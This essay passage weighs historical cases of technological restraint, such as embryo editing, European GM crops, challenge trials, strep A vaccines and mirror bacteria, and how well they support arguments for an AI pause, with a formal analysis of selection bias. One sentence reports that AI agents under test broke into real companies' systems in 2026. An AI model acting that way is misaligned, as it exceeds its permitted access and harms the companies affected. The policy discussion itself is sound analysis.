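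Companies nevertheless entered the field in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up led by the scientist Lucas Harrington, announced $30 million in funding in October and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed editing was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase were among its backers, and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Cathy Tie founded a competitor, Manhattan Genomics, the same year.

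In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies in gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines, by contrast, set out conditions for such work. Some readers took this as permission, while others pointed out that the country's health law may still forbid it. A start-up that can choose its country needs permission from only one government, so the prohibition depends on the least strict country much more than it did when the people interested were university scientists with careers to protect.

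### Genetically modified crops in Europe

After October 1998, European authorities approved no new genetically modified crops until May 2004. The halt applied to new approvals, and a type of maize called MON810 had already been approved for planting in April 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed the halt, so it was a de facto moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization, where a panel found in 2006 that Europe had caused undue delay but did not decide whether the crops were safe.

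Imports continued throughout. In 1996 Europe had approved an American soybean engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, and farmers kept buying it as animal feed. The EU still imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly from countries that grow mainly GM varieties. European shoppers rarely see a GM label because meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed don't need one.

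Approvals for import resumed in 2004, but planting hardly recovered. MON810 is the only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. A 2015 law lets each member state ban the growing of an approved crop on its territory, and more than half have used it. AI Impacts lists GM organisms among its plausible cases "in some countries", which is about right for growing the crops, but Europe did not give up using them.

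Europe is loosening its rules on gene-edited plants. Older GM methods usually insert a gene from another species, whereas editing can make small changes that might also arise through ordinary breeding. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants were still subject to the full GM rules. The European Commission proposed relaxing the rules for edited plants in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached an agreement in December 2025.

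Under the agreement, plants with a limited number of changes that breeding could also produce would be exempt from most of the GM rules once the authorities had verified their status. Seed bags would need a label, but food would not. The stricter rules would still apply to plants with more extensive changes and to those edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides. Europe's resistance to gene editing has therefore weakened, though it remains strongly resistant to older methods of genetic modification.

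### Challenge trials

An ordinary vaccine trial follows thousands of people until enough of them catch the disease by chance. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect the volunteers, so the trial can need only a few dozen people and about two months. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) traces the practice from 1796 to the present, starting with Edward Jenner, who exposed a boy to smallpox to show that cowpox had protected him.

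Abuse of research subjects led to controls on medical research. At the Willowbrook school in New York, researchers gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children. In the Tuskegee study, which became public in 1972, American officials left black men with syphilis untreated. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which established institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people.

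These boards have good reason to be cautious. A board gets the blame if it approves a trial that kills someone, but it gets little credit if a trial leads to a vaccine, and nobody holds it responsible for people who die because a vaccine came late. A drug company may gain from a faster trial, but the people who have to approve it do not. AI Impacts adds that researchers can't appeal a board's decisions.

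Human challenge trials are less rare than this suggests. AI Impacts cites at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018. *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* (Jupiter Adams-Phipps and colleagues, 2023) found 308 studies published from 1980 to 2021, with about 15,000 infected or exposed participants and no reported deaths. The trials are standard practice for malaria and several other diseases, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* calls them indispensable to the malaria vaccine R21. Researchers normally choose diseases they can cure or that are mild in healthy adults.

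Covid did not meet that condition in 2020, because doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. In *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs*, the ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman also points to uncertainty about death rates and complications. The campaign group 1Day Sooner still found 38,000 people willing to take part, and in July it published an open letter with 177 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to *United Kingdom Begins First COVID-19 Human Challenge Study*. Britain began the first study in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. Researchers gave the virus to 36 unvaccinated young adults, 18 of whom became infected. The study aimed to find a suitable dose of the virus and did not test a vaccine.

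Preparation time may have been a bigger obstacle to COVID-19 challenge trials than ethics boards. AI Impacts estimates that the trials could have saved two months if preparations had been complete by July 2020, but it also says those preparations usually take 12 to 18 months, and at least eight. Even with the minimum, a team that started in mid-March 2020 would have been ready in mid-November, after Pfizer announced the results of its ordinary trial on 9 November. Challenge trials could have been faster only if someone had done much of the preparation before the pandemic or had skipped it.

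AI Impacts does consider skipping it by exposing volunteers directly to covid patients, but calls its estimate for that plan very speculative. It names no board that rejected a covid trial. Decades of caution may still have held trials back indirectly, by leaving fewer teams and facilities ready to run them. The value of the lives and money lost through slower trials is a separate question.

### Was there a ban on strep A vaccine trials?

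Grace writes that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year. The belief that the FDA banned these trials is a common misunderstanding. Strep A is the bacterium behind many sore throats. In some people, mostly children, an infection sets off rheumatic fever, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues and can permanently damage the heart. Grace's estimate of the death toll is reasonable, and *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 639,000.

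The trouble began with a trial in Boston between 1965 and 1967, in which Benedict Massell and his colleagues injected 21 healthy children with a partly purified strep A protein every week for 18 to 33 weeks. Each child had a brother or sister who had had rheumatic fever. Two of the children then definitely developed the disease and a third probably did. These three cases came from 18 strep throat infections, a rate of 17 per cent. Massell's team compared this with a rate of 1 per cent in unvaccinated children from earlier years, who had five cases in 447 infections. But the trial had no control group, and one of the three children had caught a strain known for causing rheumatic fever.

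The FDA issued its rule in January 1979, after a panel reviewed a group of old bacterial products on the American market. Manufacturers sold these mixtures for colds, asthma and arthritis but could not say how much of any ingredient they contained. The rule barred strep A from these products. FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005) explains that the panel had explicitly declined to condemn purified strep A vaccines, which researchers were testing in people at the time. The rule "was never intended to apply" to properly tested candidate vaccines, but developers thought it did, so the FDA removed it.

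Many scientists interpret the rule as Grace does. *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis* describes a ban on research with human subjects that lasted two and a half decades, and *Differing Efficacies of Lead Group A Streptococcal Vaccine Candidates* also calls it a ban. But one trial regulated by the FDA began in 1999, while the rule was still in force, and its results appeared in August 2004, more than a year before the revocation. Asturias and colleagues wrongly list it among five trials since the "lift of the FDA ban".

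Even so, nobody reported a trial for 25 years, according to *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*. In Reuters Health's *Recombinant Multivalent Group A Strep Vaccine Shows Promise In Phase I Trial*, Karen Kotloff, who led the 1999 trial, put the gap at about 30 years. Yet Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape*, report that challenge trials in the 1970s had found up to 89 per cent protection with no serious side effects. They believe the rule unintentionally held back development, and that scientific and commercial obstacles did too. One scientific obstacle is that Strep A's main surface protein has more than 200 variants, and a vaccine against one may not protect against another.

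Like the investors who avoided English sawmills in Maas's essay, developers held back partly because of a prohibition that did not apply to them. This delayed the vaccine, and safety fears contributed, but no authority decided to go without it.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which are mirror images of each other. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and short stretches of mirror DNA, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

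In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. They supported their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that immune systems might largely fail to notice a mirror bacterium, because many of the molecules that detect and break down microbes fit only the natural forms. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. It would have trouble feeding on many natural nutrients, but it could use some, such as glycerol, that are identical to their mirror images. A mirror bacterium that escaped might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies.

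The authors thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a lot of money. They recommended that no one try unless compelling evidence showed that it was safe, and asked funders to say that they would not pay for it. They wanted work on mirror molecules to continue, since these could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Some authors were giving up their own plans. Adamala had received American public funding to work towards a mirror cell and abandoned that aim. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports that 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary, and that some of them signed a statement against creating mirror life. Scientists continued the discussion at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's International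 Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium the same year. Its recommendations don't bind governments, and a state that wanted a biological weapon could ignore them.

Researchers still disagree about which steps toward a mirror cell should be off limits. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce. But it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build, so making one would leave fewer steps to a complete organism.

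Restraint rarely comes this early. Berg's letter came after researchers had moved genes between species, and most laws against human cloning came after Dolly. When this warning came, the work was far from complete, no company was selling anything that depended on it, and only a few laboratories had the skills. People who had hoped to build mirror cells therefore had little to lose by changing their minds. But it is too early to call the case a success, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now even without the warning. The agreement will not really be tested until a laboratory could build one within a few years and has a reason to.

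## How the lists are used to argue for an AI pause

Several companies can already build more capable AI systems and expect to profit from them, whereas nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. People who want to slow AI development draw three arguments from the lists. The possibility argument is that people have held technologies back before, so they can do it again. The frequency argument is that this happens often enough to raise the odds of an AI pause. The causal argument is that certain conditions produced restraint, and that people could create those conditions for AI. Writers often fail to distinguish these arguments, although each depends on different evidence.

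### The possibility argument

1. If nobody can hold back a valuable technology, then nobody has ever done so.
2. People have deliberately held back at least one technology that was both valuable and feasible.
3. Therefore people can sometimes hold back a valuable technology, and the value of AI does not by itself make a pause impossible.

The argument depends on its second premise, which a single good case is enough to support. Germany is one, since it shut down working reactors that their owners wanted to keep running. How a compiler found the case doesn't matter, nor does the number of weak entries around it on the list. But the conclusion is weak enough that someone could accept it and still give an AI pause a one-in-a-thousand chance.

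Grace uses the argument but claims more than that slowing a technology is possible. She writes that doing so to leave time for "even probably-excessive caution is commonplace". She is much less sure what to do about AI. She tentatively guesses that some efforts to slow it would be worthwhile, but says she could go either way. Her main point is that the idea deserves thought.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace adds that people who call AI unstoppable because it is so valuable often also complain that the FDA blocks valuable medicines over minor worries. Anyone who holds both views has to explain why medicines can be stopped and AI can't. The obvious explanation is that the FDA has legal power over a market and nobody has similar power over AI, but that is a claim about present institutions, not about technology in general.

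One of the interviewers asked whether people had ever slowed something really dangerous, rather than being overcautious about something useful. Grace gave the recombinant DNA moratorium as an example, but admitted that it was unclear how dangerous those experiments were. This uncertainty doesn't weaken the argument that a pause is possible, because even needless restraint shows that people can stop, though it gives no reason to think they will stop the right things.

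Grace also makes an argument that doesn't rely on precedents. Nobody builds machines to spread caviar on roads, because nobody would gain from them. If an advanced AI system would probably kill its makers, it is worth even less to them than the caviar machine, so they have no incentive to build it and would do so only by mistake. The argument is sound if its premise holds, but the people building AI mostly don't believe that it will kill them. The historical cases matter because these developers expect large gains from a technology that critics expect to be disastrous.

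### What campaigns, books and open letters infer

The best-known open letter on pausing AI, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, and gave human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. Grace signed the letter. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which cites no precedents, goes further, calling for a ban on AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

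Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the institute, uses a similar list in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024). He mentions human cloning, germline engineering, eugenics and advanced biological weapons as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. He infers that we can make the same choice about AI that surpasses people across the board. Two of his four examples are poor. Several governments sterilised people under eugenic laws before they gave up the practice, and the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in secret. AI Impacts cites the Soviet programme as the best example of a government doing something widely thought unethical because it expected to get away with it.

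The weak examples do little to undermine Aguirre's case, because he gives them one sentence and relies on other arguments. "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that "Tool AI" under firm human control could provide nearly everything people want from the technology. It proposes a government programme for secure and trustworthy AI, on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, instead of a race to build the most powerful system.

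*Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), starts with nuclear fission, where private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight. It goes on to drugs, housing, childcare and the licensing exams that every American state sets for hairdressers. Yudkowsky and Soares think much of this regulation does more harm than good. They infer that humanity plainly can obstruct technology, and that it would be absurd to obstruct medicine and housing but not a machine that would kill everyone. The examples show that governments can make an activity slower and more expensive, but not that governments can stop it, since hairdressers are still common in America.

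The campaign group PauseAI relies on treaties as precedents. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, which the group apparently wrote around 2024, lists the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and weather warfare, the Outer Space Treaty, the NPT, and the United Nations declaration on human cloning. *La faisabilité d'une pause*, from the French campaign Pause IA, repeats the treaty argument. Both groups add that the abolition of slavery also went against strong economic interests.

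PauseAI infers from human cloning that many separate national laws may be enough to stop a technology without a treaty. The declaration on human cloning was not binding, yet some 60 countries have banned the practice fully or partly, and nobody has produced a verified human clone. This would be encouraging for an AI pause if the laws explained the absence of clones, but the danger to the offspring may explain it just as well.

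PauseAI answers readers who think AI is unlike all these cases by saying that "everything that ever happened had a first time". This is true, but it means the list of treaties isn't needed to show that a pause is possible. The precedents only help to show how likely one is.

### The frequency argument

1. People have held back a substantial share of the valuable but risky technologies that they could have pursued.
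2. AI is similar enough to those technologies for their record to count as evidence about it.
3. Therefore an AI pause is more likely than it would seem to someone who thought such restraint extremely rare.

This argument depends mostly on its first premise. To calculate the share of technologies that people held back, one needs to know how many they held back and how many they could have pursued. Maas's longlist has about 160 candidates, some of which are accidental delays. Even if all 160 were deliberate, they would make up 40 per cent of 400 comparable choices, but only 1 per cent of 16,000. Nobody has counted the choices, and the number can't be worked out from a list that includes only cases of restraint.

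Maas makes a more careful version of the argument in his Verfassungsblog essay. He thinks the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict, and often better than people expected at the time. Comparing the record with expectations is clever because it requires only forecasts and their outcomes. His best evidence is that forecasters expected far more nuclear powers than emerged. A fair test would also include people who were too hopeful, such as those who trusted the Soviet Union to keep to the Biological Weapons Convention.

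He concludes only that readers should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint, and warns that the history offers no "blueprint for a reliable policy path". He also does not claim that a pause is desirable. He notes that long-termists, who give great weight to the distant future, have generally wanted people to build advanced AI eventually, if they can do so safely, because it might help with other threats to humanity's survival. He regards restraint as a backup strategy worth studying.

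The second premise also has a problem, because many of the recorded delays were national. Italy went without nuclear plants while France built dozens. This is good evidence that one country can hold back, but it doesn't show that the world got better reactors any later. Grace replies that, for many of the technologies on her list, countries with quite different cultures became similarly cautious. She is right about human cloning and edited embryos, but not about nuclear power or genetically modified crops.

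Grace also suspects that people ignore partial success. They treat a pause that can't last forever as no pause at all, and dismiss a regulation as worthless if it would miss some projects. She admits that this may be unfair to them. Yudkowsky feared that if the most careful laboratories held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace answers that regulation and public distaste often cause delays of much more than a year or two, and that even one extra year gives researchers time to work on safety and governments time to change their minds. For an advocate of a short pause, the length of past delays is therefore at least as relevant as their number.

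### The causal argument

1. Certain conditions led people to hold back technologies in the past.
2. Those conditions apply to AI, or people could create them.
3. Therefore people could bring about restraint over AI.

The causal argument is the most useful of the three to a campaigner because it suggests what to do. It depends mainly on its second premise, but its first is also uncertain. AI Impacts studied only three cases closely, and in one of them, American nuclear power, weak demand may explain the halt as well as regulation does.

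Aguirre and PauseAI both hope to control AI through its hardware. PauseAI points out that ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs the leading ones for AI. Korzekwa, who drew the lessons from the AI Impacts studies, had earlier argued that the nuclear cases are a better guide to AI if powerful systems require large facilities and equipment that is easy to track.

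Aguirre describes how such control might work. The American government would first ask companies to stop any training run above a set amount of computation. It would then require them to register every run above a hundredth of that amount. It would also require chip makers to build in a lock, so that a large cluster of chips could run only with regular permission from an outside "custodian". Later, an international agency would receive the same reports and could refuse permission. Aguirre sets the limit at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the estimated training computation of GPT-4. Developers have since trained models with much more, so a government adopting his scheme today would have to set a higher limit or make companies return to smaller training runs.

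He acknowledges that the control would weaken over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general-purpose AI followed the same trend, the requirement would fall about a hundredfold in five years. One high-end consumer graphics card would need roughly a thousand years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. After five years, a hundred such cards could match the performance that now takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about five weeks, if linking them wasted no computing power. The agency could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to monitor more and more ordinary computers. Hardware controls therefore suit a pause of a few years better than a permanent ban.

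### Korzekwa's causes and AI in 2026

Korzekwa identifies several causes of restraint in the three studies he published for AI Impacts in 2023, but he warns that he writes with more confidence than he feels. AI has also changed a good deal since then.

He puts most weight on social norms, especially where they support a law. If Pfizer had defied the FDA and infected volunteers with covid, he thinks, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived as a company. An oil executive who paid to spray particles into the upper atmosphere would look like a film villain. People worry about AI in 2026, but there is no norm this strong against developing it. PauseAI cites polls in which almost 70 per cent of people support a pause, yet companies still announce more powerful models with pride, and investors reward them. The worry could become a norm, but a norm also needs a clear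 line, so that everyone can see when someone crosses it. A half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

Scientists have the most influence over a technology while it is young, because their communities are small, prestigious members can sway the rest, and politicians defer to what they take to be the official scientific view. The long taboo on geoengineering research depended on this influence. AI is past that stage. In 2023, Korzekwa doubted that researchers could make a field taboo once it had a large literature and many established careers, and investment in AI has grown several times over since then. In her interview with Hear This Idea, Grace guesses that it is much easier to slow a technology before particular people stand to make a fortune from it the following year, which would mean that the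 best time for an AI pause has passed.

The next condition is a memorable accident. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of medical research still cite the Tuskegee study. Korzekwa isn't sure how much these events matter as causes and how much as rhetoric, since people who already oppose a technology will naturally mention its worst failures. Germany fits both readings, since campaigners there had won a phase-out before Fukushima. AI meets this condition only in part. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of real companies, which alarmed specialists and governments, but the wider public doesn't remember any AI disaster with many victims by name.

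It would be rash to count on an early AI disaster to prompt a pause. Korzekwa observes that Chernobyl made a strong case for better reactor design, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. The reaction to an AI disaster could be just as hard to steer. Yudkowsky and Soares add that there may be no warning before a fatal AI system, and that people may respond badly to any warning they get.

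Korzekwa's fourth cause is that people blame regulators for harm but not for delay, which also made ethics boards wary of challenge trials. This can hold back a technology only if somebody has the power to refuse it and gains nothing by agreeing to it. AI mostly lacks such a body in 2026. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before a company trains it. Some companies paused training or delayed releases during the year, but they decided for themselves when to resume.

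He suggests considering something like an ethics board for AI. A government could create one by law, which makes this the easiest of his causes to reproduce. But the board's officials might not have the same incentive to lean towards refusal. If they expected a foreign rival to take the lead, the public might blame them for delay, which would remove that incentive.

Korzekwa also found that limits on use slow a technology's development, as they may have done with nuclear power. He was very uncertain whether this would hold for AI. A company can test and improve a model inside its own data centre, and AI systems already help write the code for their successors. A ban on selling advanced models would cut the income that pays for research, but it would not prevent the research.

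### Features that AI lacks

Maas names three features that seem to have helped states or companies hold back on their own: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in firm control of the technology, and public aversion. He judged in 2022 that all three were absent or weaker for AI.

The first two items on Maas's list are clearly still missing for AI. AI companies sell each model while they work on the next, whereas the builders of the nuclear-powered aircraft had nothing to sell until it flew, so they lost no customers when it was cancelled. The US Air Force could also end Project West Ford alone, but no single company or ministry could end AI. Judging by PauseAI's polls, public aversion has grown since Maas wrote, and it is the only item on his list that campaigners can hope to change.

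PauseAI argues that a pause has the advantage of leaving current products alone and threatening few companies able to lobby against it. People could indeed keep the chatbots they already use, but the claim about lobbying was doubtful even when PauseAI made it, since a pause would hit some of the richest companies in the world.

Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that helped states agree on weapons bans, and he doesn't expect any one method to work reliably. He suggests that lawyers look beyond treaties. They could influence how officials perceive AI, change the balance of interests between government departments, or redirect investment in computer hardware towards safer kinds of AI. The last idea builds on his explanation that neural networks started slowly because suitable hardware happened to be scarce. Governments might deliberately create a similar shortage to hold back a line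 of research.

### When partial success is not enough

Korzekwa's most serious doubt is that a ban on AI may have to be almost complete to work. With most technologies, the harm grows with the number built. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a policy that prevents 95 per cent of plants prevents most of the harm. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a policy that stopped 95 per cent of developers might achieve very little.

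Suppose twenty developers could build such a system, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking the ban. On average, one will break it, which would be a good result for most laws. But the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. For that chance to fall to 5 per cent, each developer's chance of breaking the ban would have to be about a quarter of 1 per cent.

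Several of the best precedents look worse by this standard. The rules against editing embryos held almost everywhere, but one scientist in Shenzhen still edited embryos that became three children. The NPT probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, yet nine states have them. This is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because the title of their book commits them to the view that one violation is fatal, whereas drug laws and building rules can still work when people break them every day. Of the examples in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, only the controls on enriched uranium come close to what they need.

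The objection is weaker against a short pause. If only a handful of companies can afford to train the most advanced systems, a government has few developers to watch, and any developer that cheats has to catch up with the leaders before it can cause a disaster. A violation would then shorten the pause without making it worthless. This depends on the number of capable developers staying small, which becomes less likely as costs fall.

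### The presumption in favour of progress

Advocates of a pause also have to answer people who think past progress counts heavily against stopping any technology. Some of them predict that regulation will fail. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected this because everyone "likes scientific research and technological development", which creates jobs and cures diseases. Her list is a good answer to him because medical research also creates jobs and cures diseases, and societies often slow it.

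The moral version is harder to answer. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a technology should need very strong evidence of danger, because new technology has made people much healthier and richer and many earlier alarms were exaggerated. The lists partly support this view. The harm that biologists feared from recombinant DNA never appeared, and a misread rule delayed vaccines against strep A. Advocates of a pause also regard some of their own precedents as mistakes. Korzekwa calls public support for current nuclear safety rules gravely mistaken, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe the FDA kills more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones.

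Grace replies that people can favour technology and be enthusiastic about the future while still rejecting particular technologies, such as radioactive toothpaste. Yudkowsky and Soares would compensate for an AI pause by speeding up other fields, such as nuclear power and medical research, and pursuing bold science that "leaves behind survivors". Aguirre argues that if people wait, they can still build advanced AI later and almost everyone will enjoy the benefits, but if they rush and lose control, they can't go back. The exceptions would include people who die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. Keep The Future Human concedes that cures would take longer and calls this a real cost.

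Aguirre's reply is strong if AI could permanently end human control. The presumption is based on technologies whose failures people survived and corrected, so it is a poor guide to a technology that might leave nobody able to correct anything. But a defender of progress can accept this and still deny that AI is such a technology. Judging whether fears about AI are better founded than those about recombinant DNA requires evidence about AI systems, which lists of older technologies don't contain.

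The presumption is also a weaker argument against a short pause than against a permanent ban, because a mistaken pause does less harm. The recombinant DNA moratorium delayed some experiments by only a few months.

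## Selection bias in the lists

None of the four lists counts the technologies that looked both tempting and dangerous and that people built anyway. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often people hold back, and the frequency argument for an AI pause depends on that rate. This is a form of selection bias, because whether a case enters the lists depends on the outcome they are meant to measure. Several entries also misdescribe what happened, but correcting them would not remove the bias. Writers who believe that technology can't be stopped have compiled lists with the opposite bias.

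### The missing denominator

The 160 or so candidates on Maas's longlist could be most of the comparable choices that people have faced, or less than 1 per cent of them. Finding more cases of restraint doesn't show which, because the total number of choices is still unknown. Forty more cases would raise the rate of restraint from 80 to 100 per cent if there were 200 choices, but only from 0.8 to 1 per cent if there were 20,000.

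Calculating a rate also requires counting the technologies given up and the technologies adopted in the same unit. Someone who counts each country's decision to give up nuclear weapons would have to count each country's decision to build railways as well.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people could have pursued 1,000 tempting technologies and gave up 300 of them, so the true rate of restraint is 30 per cent. An ordinary observer notices 20 per cent of the forgone technologies and 90 per cent of the pursued ones. A compiler looking for restraint notices 90 per cent of the forgone technologies and 10 per cent of the pursued ones.

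| | Forgone | Pursued | Rate of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Noticed by the ordinary observer | 60 | 630 | about 9% |
| Noticed by the compiler | 270 | 70 | about 79% |

In general, let *r* be the true rate of restraint, *f* the chance of noticing a forgone technology and *p* the chance of noticing a pursued one. The apparent rate *a* is then

*a* = *rf* / (*rf* + (1 − *r*)*p*).

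For the ordinary observer, this is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63), or about 0.087. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

*a* / (1 − *a*) = *r* / (1 − *r*) × *f* / *p*.

The bias therefore depends only on the ratio *f*/*p*. Someone who misses nine in ten technologies of each kind still gets the right rate on average, but can be badly wrong after missing few of one kind and most of the other. In the example, the ratio is 2/9 for the observer and 9 for the compiler.

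If a list includes no pursued technologies, *p* is zero and the apparent rate is 100 per cent, whatever the true rate is. All four lists leave out pursued technologies, so no correction can recover the true rate from them.

### Cherry-picking and forgetting

Critics who accuse the compilers of cherry-picking are in effect claiming that *f*/*p* is far above one. They are right about the lists, though the compilers were open about looking for restraint. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay argues, in effect, that *f*/*p* is below one for everybody else, because people readily remember frightening new weapons and failed arms control, while proposals that nobody built become "obscure footnotes". A reader of Harrison's post made a similar point about protests. When campaigners win early, the technology later looks as if it was doomed anyway, but a losing campaign can go on for years in public view.

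Both complaints can be correct, because they describe different people. Maas has good reason to distrust anyone who says, from general knowledge, that restraint hardly ever happens. But that doesn't give him a reason to trust a rate based on his own longlist, which he compiled by searching for the cases that others forget.

The correction for forgetting depends on how much more often people forget forgone technologies than pursued ones. Suppose an observer thinks people forgo 1 per cent of tempting technologies. If that observer is ten times as likely to notice a pursued technology as a forgone one, the true rate is about 9 per cent. For the true rate to be 50 per cent, the observer would have to be 99 times as likely to notice the pursued one. People also forget many pursued technologies, such as the quadraphonic records of the 1970s, which makes such an extreme ratio less plausible.

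### Suleyman's list of failures

In *The Coming Wave*, under the heading "Have We Ever Said No?", Mustafa Suleyman finds that nearly all past attempts to hold technology back failed. In *From the Page*, an excerpt on his publisher's website, Suleyman (2025) defines containment as the "ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he finds only one partial success, the containment of nuclear weapons. He attributes it to their cost and complexity and to the fear of mutual destruction.

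Suleyman's examples of failed efforts to block technologies include Queen Elizabeth I's attempt to stop new knitting machines, the Ottoman ban on printing, imperial China's refusal of British manufactures, and the closure of Japan under the shoguns. A reviewer for the Raspberry Pi Official Magazine objected that these were "a handful of cherry-picked examples". Critics make the same charge against Maas and Grace. Chlorofluorocarbons seem an obvious omission. Suleyman mentions them in the same chapter as an example of unforeseen harm, but governments have since phased out nearly all production of them under the Montreal Protocol.

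Suleyman's definition also counts long delays as failures. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) reports that the Ottomans waited almost three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish, although they adopted new military technology quickly. Suleyman can count this as a failure because the presses eventually came. An advocate of a pause could count it as one of the longest delays on record, but it would be a poor example to follow, since the paper attributes the delay to rulers protecting their own legitimacy.

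To support his view that technologies spread by default, Suleyman points to a study that identified 24 general-purpose technologies in human history. This appears to be *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. One of its criteria is that the technology comes to be widely used across the economy. A technology that people permanently held back could not meet it, so *f* is zero and the apparent rate of restraint is zero whatever the true rate is. The lists of restraint have the same selection bias in the opposite direction.

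Suleyman treats containment as necessary, though historically rare, and proposes policies to achieve it. A reviewer at Air University, a US Air Force institution, complained that the history undermines his call to action. Mitcham and Fuchs found the policy proposals the most problematic part of the book.

### Kelly's thousand years of prohibitions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, searched more systematically. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, a blog post he seems to have written in early 2006, he looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past thousand years. He counted a ban if a nation, culture or religious group had officially prohibited a specific technology, and left out bans by individuals and small localities. He found about 40.

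A handful of bans lasted a century or more. Kelly lists bans of 300 years on exploration ships in Ming China (although the dynasty lasted only 276), 200 years on silk reeling in Italy and a century on guns in Japan. He concludes that bans are rare, hard to enforce and don't last much longer than the technology would have taken to become obsolete anyway.

The rarity of bans is weak evidence that they fail. If a government never tried to ban bicycles, for example, their spread was not the failure of a ban. To measure failure, Kelly would need to know how many of the 40 bans collapsed because people evaded them and how many ended because the government no longer wanted them. The bans also had mixed motives. The French ban on machine-made cotton, for instance, was meant to protect household businesses, not public safety.

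His rule also excludes several of the cases that matter most for an AI pause. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA was a request from scientists, and Harvard ended SCoPEx without a government ban.

Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that recent bans were shorter. But he included only bans that had ended. On a chart drawn in 2006, a ban that began in 1996 can appear only if it lasted ten years or less, while a ban that began in 1506 could have lasted five centuries. Recent bans would look shorter on such a chart even if the typical length of bans had not changed. Kelly may still be right that faster technological change shortens bans, but he needs other evidence.

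Despite his title, Kelly is fairly sympathetic to delay. He calls prohibitions "in effect postponements", admits that it is much harder to say whether they work while they last, and notes that the Amish find delay useful enough. Someone who wants AI companies to stop for three years could accept almost all of this. Kelly and Maas both cite the case of Japanese guns, Maas to show how long restraint can last and Kelly to show that it ends. Historians doubt, however, that the shoguns banned guns at all.

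### The choice of comparison class

A comparison class is the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. Harrison rejects general-purpose technologies as the comparison class for restraining AI, partly because individual tinkerers developed many of them. Some, such as fire and the domestication of animals, also existed before any state could have forbidden them. The motives for restraint differ too, because the Luddites were defending their livelihoods, while groups such as PauseAI mainly fear a future catastrophe.

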